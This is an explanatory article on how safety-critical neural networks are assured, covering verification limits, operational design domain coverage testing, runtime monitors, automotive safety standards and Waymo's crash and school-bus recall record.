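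To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a precise condition on pixel values that is true exactly when an image contains a pedestrian. It would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Nobody has written such a condition. A person can label any single image, but that doesn't give the right answer for other images. If someone wrote a program that gave the right answer for every image, engineers could use it instead of the network.

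Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for one human-labelled image stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. For the competition's vision transformers, the limit is one brightness level out of 255. In the object-detection problems, the network must still find the same object after small changes to the image, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

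Local robustness is useful because people have fooled many networks with image changes too small to see, but each proof covers only images that are almost identical to the original. In another set of problems, a camera in a room turns very slightly or moves a tiny distance, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools proved that the network's answer stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases. A car at walking pace moves a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second, so its next video frame would be well outside the range of the proof.

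A network can also be robust without being accurate. The two vision transformers classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network classified 84 percent of test images correctly and was provably robust to changes of two brightness levels on 66 percent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, was correct on 57 percent and provably robust on 35 percent.

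A more ambitious approach uses another neural network to define the images. In one set of competition problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, then draws a car at that distance. A solver checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can draw within a small range of inputs. This reduces thousands of pixels to five inputs and gives each image a known answer. The solver α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But the proofs cover only what the generator can draw. If it never draws a car covered in snow, the proofs provide no evidence about snow-covered cars. The specification is also wrong if the generator draws a car at the wrong distance.

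The competition's sentence classifiers have the same problem. They are meant to screen questions to a chatbot, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers rewrite a sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, and a language model turns each version into 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box that contains all these versions and use a solver to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The proof succeeded for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

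Even a successful proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new way of asking the same question may also fall outside the box. Some failures may not matter, because a box can contain points that no real sentence produces.

To prove properties of the chatbot's own answers, engineers would need a formal definition of something like "harmful medical advice". Whether advice is harmful depends on the patient's illness, age and other medicines, and the conversation may not mention any of these. AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, but someone still has to state exactly what to prove.

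## Showing that tests cover the operating conditions

Nobody can define a pedestrian or a runway sign in terms of pixels, so makers of camera-based systems depend mostly on tests. They have to show that the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. For a neural network, a written ODD does part of what links between requirements and code do for ordinary software. Developers can use it to find operating conditions for which they have no data, and data from conditions in which the network will never be used.

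### Writing down the domain

A simple operational design domain (ODD) may consist of only a few limits. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the aerospace center DLR, list altitude, lighting, weather and a geofence as possible parameters. A fuller ODD also includes exclusions and dependencies between parameters.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe the ODD of a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It has six numerical parameters:

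| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the path | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways angle of the path | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The ODD excludes darkness, fog, rain, partly hidden runways and runways without distinctive markings. It also excludes positions from which the airplane could be approaching more than one runway.

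The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, as when the speed limit is lower in rain. EASA wants developers to define these dependencies and trace the parameters to the conditions in which the larger system operates. The network's ODD may be narrower than those conditions, for example if the airplane flies in rain but the network works only in dry weather. Developers may also add parameters that matter only to the network, such as blur from a vibrating camera.

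Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images against the six ranges and found that only 7,868, or 64 percent, fell within them. They removed the rest before training. They couldn't check the weather this way because the dataset didn't record it.

### Complete and representative data

Test data are complete if no important region of the ODD is missing. They are representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in operation. A set with as many snowy landings as clear ones might be complete, but it would not be representative of flights in Spain.

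To measure completeness, engineers divide each parameter's range into bins. A cell is a combination of one bin from each parameter. Eight parameters with ten bins each give 100 million cells, which would take more than three years to cover at one test per second.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number. Its pairwise form requires every value of each parameter to occur at least once with every value of every other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 2,800 value pairs. Each test sets all eight parameters and so covers 28 value pairs, which means at least 100 tests are needed. Engineers usually need somewhat more because some value pairs are repeated across tests.

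Pairwise coverage can miss failures that depend on three conditions at once. Suppose a network misses the runway only when the sun is low, the surface is wet and the approach is steep. The tests could include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. There are 56,000 combinations of three values, and 100 tests cover at most a tenth of them. Those tests cover only one in a million of the combinations that specify a value for every condition.

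Wiesbrock (2026) objects in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that combinatorial testing ignores how often each condition occurs. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 percent. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs according to the real ratio.

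Wiesbrock proposes giving every cell a probability and drawing test cases at random according to those probabilities. A self-driving train might meet too many combinations of track, signal and weather for anyone to enter a probability for each, so engineers would specify how often each value occurs and how the parameters affect one another. An algorithm would then calculate the probability of each combination.

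This random sampling also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the permitted failure rate is one in 1,000 and the system's true rate is half that. Wiesbrock's formula requires about 31,500 tests to keep the risk of rejecting this system and the risk of accepting one at the limit to 5 percent each. The 3/*p* rule requires 3,000 tests without a failure, but this acceptable system would pass them all only about 22 percent of the time.

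### Removing combinations that can't matter

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach than pairwise testing. They require at least one test in every relevant cell, and try to make this feasible by reducing the number of cells.

Developers begin by grouping parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They must check that the grouping doesn't hide a difference that affects safety. They then separate the dependencies between parameters into deterministic ones, which follow from physics, and random ones, which are matters of probability. An airplane's maximum climb rate makes some future altitudes impossible, so developers can remove combinations that include them. Snow in June is unlikely but possible, so developers keep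 those combinations unless the regulator agrees to ignore very unlikely conditions.

Next, developers divide the remaining space into bins, with narrower ones where an error would matter more. A program then lists the bins that contain no tests, so that developers can write a new test for each.

The researchers tried this on VCAS, the simplified vertical collision-avoidance system that DLR also used for its Safety Nets:

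| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full set has 55,296,000 cells. Keeping only one bin for the intruder's vertical speed and one for the previous advisory leaves 192,000.

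Two constraints reduce the number of cells further. The airplane can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and the researchers count a vertical gap of 100 feet as a near collision. With *t* seconds left, an intruder that flies level therefore matters only if it is within about 100 + 53*t* feet vertically, which is 633 feet at ten seconds. The researchers also removed encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together, these constraints left 76,416 cells, a reduction of 60.2 percent.

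They compared these cells with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent, but only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones, or 2.62 percent. The constraints removed more than two-thirds of the cells that the simulations had reached. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that the amount of data is a poor measure of coverage.

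The trial tested only part of the method. The researchers didn't group any parameters or model any random dependencies, and they gave each parameter bins of equal width. Most of the reduction came from collapsing two parameters to one bin each. A single bin is reasonable for the intruder's vertical speed in simulations where the intruder always flies level, but real intruders climb and descend. A single bin is harder to justify for the previous advisory, because VCAS has a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories. A cell can therefore count as covered even if eight of the nine networks have never run there.

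Stefani and colleagues say their constraints remove no combination relevant to safety, but this is doubtful for the second constraint. Suppose the airplane is 200 feet below a level intruder and descending, with 40 seconds left. The second constraint removes this cell because the vertical gap is growing. But a test there could reveal that the network mistakenly advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, which would bring the airplane to the intruder's altitude about eight seconds after it starts climbing at that rate.

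### Comparing the data with real operation

The same group measured representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). For each parameter, developers first choose a target distribution, which describes how often each value should occur. They take it from real operations if they can, and otherwise from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgment, in that order of preference. They also record the reason for their choice.

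The researchers compared simulation data for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, with targets based on expert judgment. They began with the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance suggests. In samples this large, however, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the test rejected a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly. They replaced it with two measures of how large the difference is. If *Pᵢ* is the target share of the data in bin *i* and *Qᵢ* is the actual share, then

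Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ *Pᵢ* ln(*Pᵢ*/*Qᵢ*)

Cramér's *V* = √(Σ (*Qᵢ* − *Pᵢ*)²/*Pᵢ*).

The divergence and *V* are both zero for a perfect match. If the target is half day and half night, data split 60 to 40 give a divergence of 0.02 and a *V* of 0.2. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.51 and 0.8. The researchers rate a divergence of 0.5 or a *V* of 0.4 as a failure, but these thresholds are their own guidelines.

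| Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| HCAS: bearing | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
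| HCAS: intruder's speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

To pass, a parameter needs data in every bin and a good result on both measures. Four of the eight parameters passed. The altitude data filled 90 percent of the bins but were mostly within 500 feet of the intruder, while the target distribution spread widely over 2,800 feet above and below. A test of representativeness is only as good as its target distribution, and this one may be the problem, because Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters also cluster at small altitude differences.

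The values of *V* also seem inconsistent with the reported divergences. By the formula above, a *V* of 0.28 for bearing would limit the divergence to about 0.7 in a dataset of this size, but the reported divergence is 1.12. The program may have also divided by the number of bins, which would make *V* too low and the "good" and "moderate" ratings largely meaningless.

### More coverage where failures cost more

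EASA expects that data requirements could become stricter as the assurance level rises, as structural coverage requirements do under DO-178C. For example, it might accept some overlap between training and test data for a low-criticality application, but not for a high-criticality one.

EASA doesn't set a bin width, a number of samples per cell or a maximum divergence for any level. Stefani and colleagues infer from its guidance that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters. They report that engineers in an earlier trial by EASA and Collins Aerospace checked completeness by looking at a chart. Without a rule for bin widths, a coverage figure means little by itself, because a single test gives 100 percent coverage if each parameter has only one bin.

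Developers could still test more finely where failures would be more serious. Halving the bin width of all three remaining VCAS parameters would multiply the 76,416 cells by eight, to about 611,000. Halving it only in the most critical tenth of the cells would bring the total to about 130,000.

They could also run more tests in each critical cell. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that the failure rate is below one in 100 takes 300 random tests per cell without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000. Applying the stricter limit to every VCAS cell would take about 229 million tests, while applying it to a critical tenth of the cells and the looser limit to the rest would take about 44 million. That many tests may be feasible for a small network in a simulator, but not for one that needs new photographs of real runways.

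These extra tests make the data less representative, but developers can weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as in the cats and dogs example. They also need a separate limit on the error rate in critical regions, because the average rate can be acceptable while the rate in one region is dangerous. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss a person on a railway track once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. Developers could likewise check night, fog and other dangerous conditions separately.

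Stefani and colleagues plan to set tighter tolerances for parameters that matter more to safety and to calculate how many samples each bin needs. They think their criterion cannot support certification until it has these tolerances.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A test set can cover every cell of the operational design domain (ODD) and still miss a condition that affects performance. If worn paint causes a runway detector to make errors but the ODD has no parameter for paint wear, coverage can reach 100 percent even though no test includes a runway with worn paint.

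One way to find such parameters is to start from possible accidents. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They begin with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and use a fault tree to trace the events that could cause it. They link failure to detect the pedestrian to light, sun angle, rain, fog, snow and speed, and failure to brake in time to wet, snowy or gravel surfaces. They give many of these conditions measurable limits, such as visibility in metres for fog, and refine the limits using simulated drives. EASA also expects experts to review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are complete. Both approaches can still miss a condition that nobody thinks of, such as worn paint.

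Developers can also derive the ODD from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, score a new condition against each recorded one. The score is highest when the two match and falls smoothly with the distance between them. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if its combined score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using separate data, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of normal conditions.

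The researchers tested this on VCAS and HCAS, whose true ODDs they knew. Over 99 percent of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude about 10 percent of normal conditions, it accepted only 59 percent of the test points inside the VCAS ODD and 46 percent of those inside the HCAS ODD. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either ODD.

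The method also handles gaps better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. When the researchers removed a region from the VCAS domain, the hull accepted 54.7 percent of test points there. Their method accepted 4.2 percent, or 0.55 percent when they also supplied examples from the forbidden region.

This can reveal dependencies that experts missed, but only among parameters that somebody recorded. A log of altitudes and speeds wouldn't reveal worn paint, for example. Christensen and colleagues also caution that the data show where a system has operated, not where it is safe, so a dangerous condition that occurs in the recordings stays inside the ODD.

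### Failures inside a covered cell

A cell counts as covered after one test, but the network may still fail elsewhere in it. For a camera, a cell such as "snow, dusk, 500 metres from the runway" contains an enormous number of possible images. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also note that a network may treat similar inputs very differently, so evenly spaced tests don't exercise its internal calculations evenly.

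Wiesbrock proposes dividing cells until the network is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each one. Random tests in a cell then give a fair estimate of the failure rate across it, though Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. For small networks with few inputs, a solver can sometimes prove a property for a whole cell. Otherwise, developers can only run more tests and estimate a failure rate, which does not rule out failures.

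### Detecting that the system has left its domain

In operation, the system also needs a way to recognise when it has left the ODD. Dario and colleagues tried three runtime monitors with their runway detector:

- An ODD monitor compares the airplane's position and attitude with the six permitted ranges. It uses simple rules, so developers can verify it more easily than a network.
- An out-of-distribution monitor rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
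- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks inside the network for values unlike those it produced when it found runways correctly.

The researchers tested the network on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that it had not seen before, and it made an error on 20.2 percent of them. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images it got wrong, but they also rejected images it had handled correctly, amounting to 31.1 percent of the whole set. In total, they rejected about 41 percent of the images, and the error rate among the rest fell only to 17.7 percent. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught nearly as many errors.

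That comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the domain even when the network is right, because no test evidence supports using the network on them. The out-of-distribution monitor also did much better on some damaged images. Under strong noise, the network failed on 81.6 percent of images, and the monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. But under a moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those failures.

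Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. A landing system receives many images, so it could ignore a few rejected ones. If the monitors kept rejecting images, the pilots would have to land by other means or abandon the approach.

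## Driverless cars: safety ratings, test miles and crash records

Aviation standards keep neural networks away from functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Road-vehicle standards have no such limit, and driverless taxis that use neural networks to recognise pedestrians already carry passengers. The evidence for their safety comes partly from standards that the industry first wrote for cars with drivers, and partly from the miles the taxis have driven.

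### A braking fault with and without a driver

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. It deals with harm from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. To find the ASIL, a maker rates each hazard on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
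- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how hard it is for the driver to prevent the harm.

The standard then gives the ASIL in a grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces. The grid is equivalent to adding the three ratings, with a total of 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. If the total is lower, or any rating is 0, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality control is enough.

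Suppose an electronic fault halves a car's braking force in city traffic. The car could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Cars brake in traffic on nearly every trip, so the exposure is E4. The driver can press the pedal harder, pull the parking brake or steer away. Under ISO 26262's guidance, the controllability is C2 if at least 90 percent of drivers could usually avoid the harm. In that case, the three numbers add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

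In a driverless car, the passengers in the back can't reach a pedal and a remote operator couldn't react in time. Controllability therefore becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same fault is now rated ASIL D. The rating rises only because nobody can limit the consequences any more. The brakes are the same, and the rating doesn't depend on how well the software drives.

The automated system might detect the weak braking and switch to a second set of brakes, but this doesn't lower the rating, because makers rate the hazard before they count safety measures. The second set of brakes is a way to meet ASIL D. ISO 26262 also lets a maker split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, such as two braking channels that each meet ASIL B. The split can also pair an ASIL D monitor with a component that has no ASIL, which is one way to use a neural network that could never meet ASIL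 D by itself.

The ratings involve judgment, so two companies can rate the same fault differently. To reduce these differences, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives a method and sample results for collision hazards in passenger cars.

### What ASIL D requires

For random hardware faults, ASIL D sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, ten times stricter than ASIL B or C. It also limits faults that would cause the hazard on their own to 1 percent of the safety-related hardware's failure rate.

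Like DO-178C, ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software. It lists development and test methods, and for each ASIL it marks a method as highly recommended, recommended or neither. It highly recommends MC/DC, the test measure that aviation requires at level A, only at ASIL D. It recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D and makes no recommendation about it at A and B. IEC 61508 recommends formal verification more strongly at SIL 4. A car maker, like an aircraft maker, can therefore reach the top rating without a mathematical proof.

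The ASIL also affects who checks the work. At ASIL D, the person who assesses functional safety must be independent of the department that developed the product, including that department's management and its authority to release the product.

### Harm without a malfunction

A driverless car can kill someone while every part of it works as designed. The camera takes a sharp picture, the computer runs the network correctly, and the network still fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it doesn't cover this case.

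ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires makers of driverless cars to list the weaknesses of their sensors and algorithms, along with the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or a dirty lens. The maker tests the scenarios it knows to be dangerous and searches for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances in varied traffic. It must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

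Under ISO 21448, the maker chooses its own acceptance criterion, such as causing fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and converts it into a testing target. A more severe harm normally calls for a stricter criterion, and so for more evidence, but the standard has no ASILs and doesn't specify how many tests a fatal hazard needs.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It applies even where ISO 21448 doesn't, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Each project has to produce an assurance argument for its AI components, because ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for AI processes or products when the uses are so varied and the technology changes so fast. The evidence covers the data from design to maintenance, tests of the AI component and the whole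 system, and a safety analysis that concentrates on the model's shortcomings. It also covers operation on the road, including new validation and approval when developers retrain the model.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis. The network's safety requirements include an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which comes from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't convert ASIL D, the strictest level, into a required detection rate for pedestrians, so the developer has to justify the rate it uses.

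UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the autonomous vehicle as a whole. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe as a taxi in Phoenix. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the car stays stopped for school buses, each with its own tests and road data. UL 4600 lists the topics the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment. The maker must also choose measurements that would show if a claim is wrong once the car is in service.

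UL 4600 has no pass mark and doesn't vary its demands by ASIL. This makes it usable for unforeseen kinds of systems, but leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. A maker can write a persuasive safety argument despite having misjudged a hazard, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet has no deaths at all, the 3/*p* rule gives the distance needed to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below that figure:

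ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. The result would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take much longer. The uncertainty of a count of *k* deaths is about ±1.96/√*k* as a share of the count, so it falls to 20 percent at 96 deaths. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

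These distances are large but may be feasible. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the limit for one catastrophic failure in an airplane. Road tests can therefore provide evidence about a car's overall death rate that flight tests can't provide about aircraft software. But road tests can't provide such evidence for each part of the car, because demonstrating the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take about 7.5 billion miles of driving without a failure.

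### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The miles were in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
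|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rates were exact, so they reflect chance variation only in Waymo's crashes.

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that all operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety. The data include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash data for this group come from police reports, and mileage from state estimates. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match where in each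 city its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes.

Human drivers fail to report many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries by assuming that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't correct the other two figures, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in them than it should.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The mileage data don't show the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. Some Waymo cars travel empty between customers, so they have fewer people in them to injure, but this can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, since airbags go off in empty cars too. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures robotaxis against average driving and doesn't show whether they drive better than an attentive,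 sober person.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but others can repeat it with the public data. A journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent rarer than for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. In Waymo's latest data, the reduction is smallest, at 48 percent, for injury crashes in which one vehicle hits another from behind, which a careful driver in front can do less to prevent.

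This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same places. The difference is too large for the known weaknesses of the comparison to explain.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. Any fatal crashes are among the three in the top row of the table, except any for which Waymo couldn't get a police report. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million they require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

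A proper comparison for city streets would also use local human crash rates instead of the national rate, and count crashes in the same unit as Waymo. Waymo counts a crash each time one of its cars is involved. Counted this way, a fatal collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, once for each car, so the human rate is higher than the number of crashes per mile. This comparison might need fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo says it still has too few.

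There is some indirect evidence that driverless cars reduce deaths. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, unless the remaining crashes are unusually lethal. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the company ran this test itself, and the result depends on how realistically the simulator models other people's reactions.

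### School buses

While Waymo's overall record was improving, its cars repeatedly broke the rule on stopping for school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until the signals are off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature became dangerous only in combination with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, which Waymo released in a software update in August 2025. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

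Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove past it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company fixed the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo not to operate when children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply.

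Violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

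NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the recall had corrected the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

Crash statistics are a poor way to find this kind of defect. None of the violations that led to the recall caused a collision, so they didn't appear in Waymo's crash counts. Even if some had, the average would have hidden them. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, always drives past it, and seriously injures a child once in 10,000 passes. That adds 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would roughly double to 0.02, which is still about 90 percent below the human rate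 of 0.21.

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. If the robotaxis did so less often, replacing human drivers would make children safer even with the defect. The defect would still be worth fixing, because it is much easier to correct than human carelessness. One software change had introduced it, and another reached the whole fleet in under two weeks.

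The average also pools every software version Waymo has used, and most of the 271.3 million miles were driven on older versions. A new release can change how the cars behave, as it did around buses. Waymo acknowledges that the crash record doesn't establish whether a particular release is safe, and uses its safety case and other checks for that.

"Stay stopped while the signals are on" is an unusually clear requirement. Developers can test it in simulation before every release, with different buses, streets and traffic. They could perhaps also prove that the planning software never starts the car moving while another part of the software reports active signals. Attempting such a proof would probably have exposed the 2025 defect, because the car had already recognised the bus and was yielding to it. It wouldn't have prevented the January case, in which a remote assistant gave the car the wrong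 answer about the signals. Cases like that require separate evidence of how reliable the remote assistants are.

Waymo has had similar problems in other conditions. NHTSA announced a 2026 recall because the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Another recall concerned cars driving into standing water on faster roads. In both cases, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, by restricting freeway driving and tightening its weather limits, while its engineers worked on the software.

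### The UN rules and what they require

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules consist of two texts with the same technical basis. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how to use it.

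The binding text isn't yet in force. The Secretary-General received it on 28 July 2026, and according to a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months, so the earliest it could be adopted is late January 2027.

Both texts apply to cars that can do all the driving within a defined operational design domain, including those whose driver must take over when asked. A maker needs a safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life, and a safety case that the authority reviews. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and auditors check whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that makers must record safety data in the car, monitor performance after sale, and show that their simulators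 are credible.

The rules have no grades like the ASILs. Makers of a slow shuttle and a motorway taxi must provide the same types of evidence, although the shuttle's maker should have fewer dangerous scenarios to cover. The rules set a general standard, that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than a fixed set of driving tests or a required number of miles.

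That standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but vaguer. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls it a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator" and leaves makers to explain how they apply it. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Investigation*, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Once the child appeared, the computer may well have braked sooner than a person could, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because children were nearby. Whether the car met the standard depends on the maker's model of a careful driver, so an assessor has to examine that model as well as the car.

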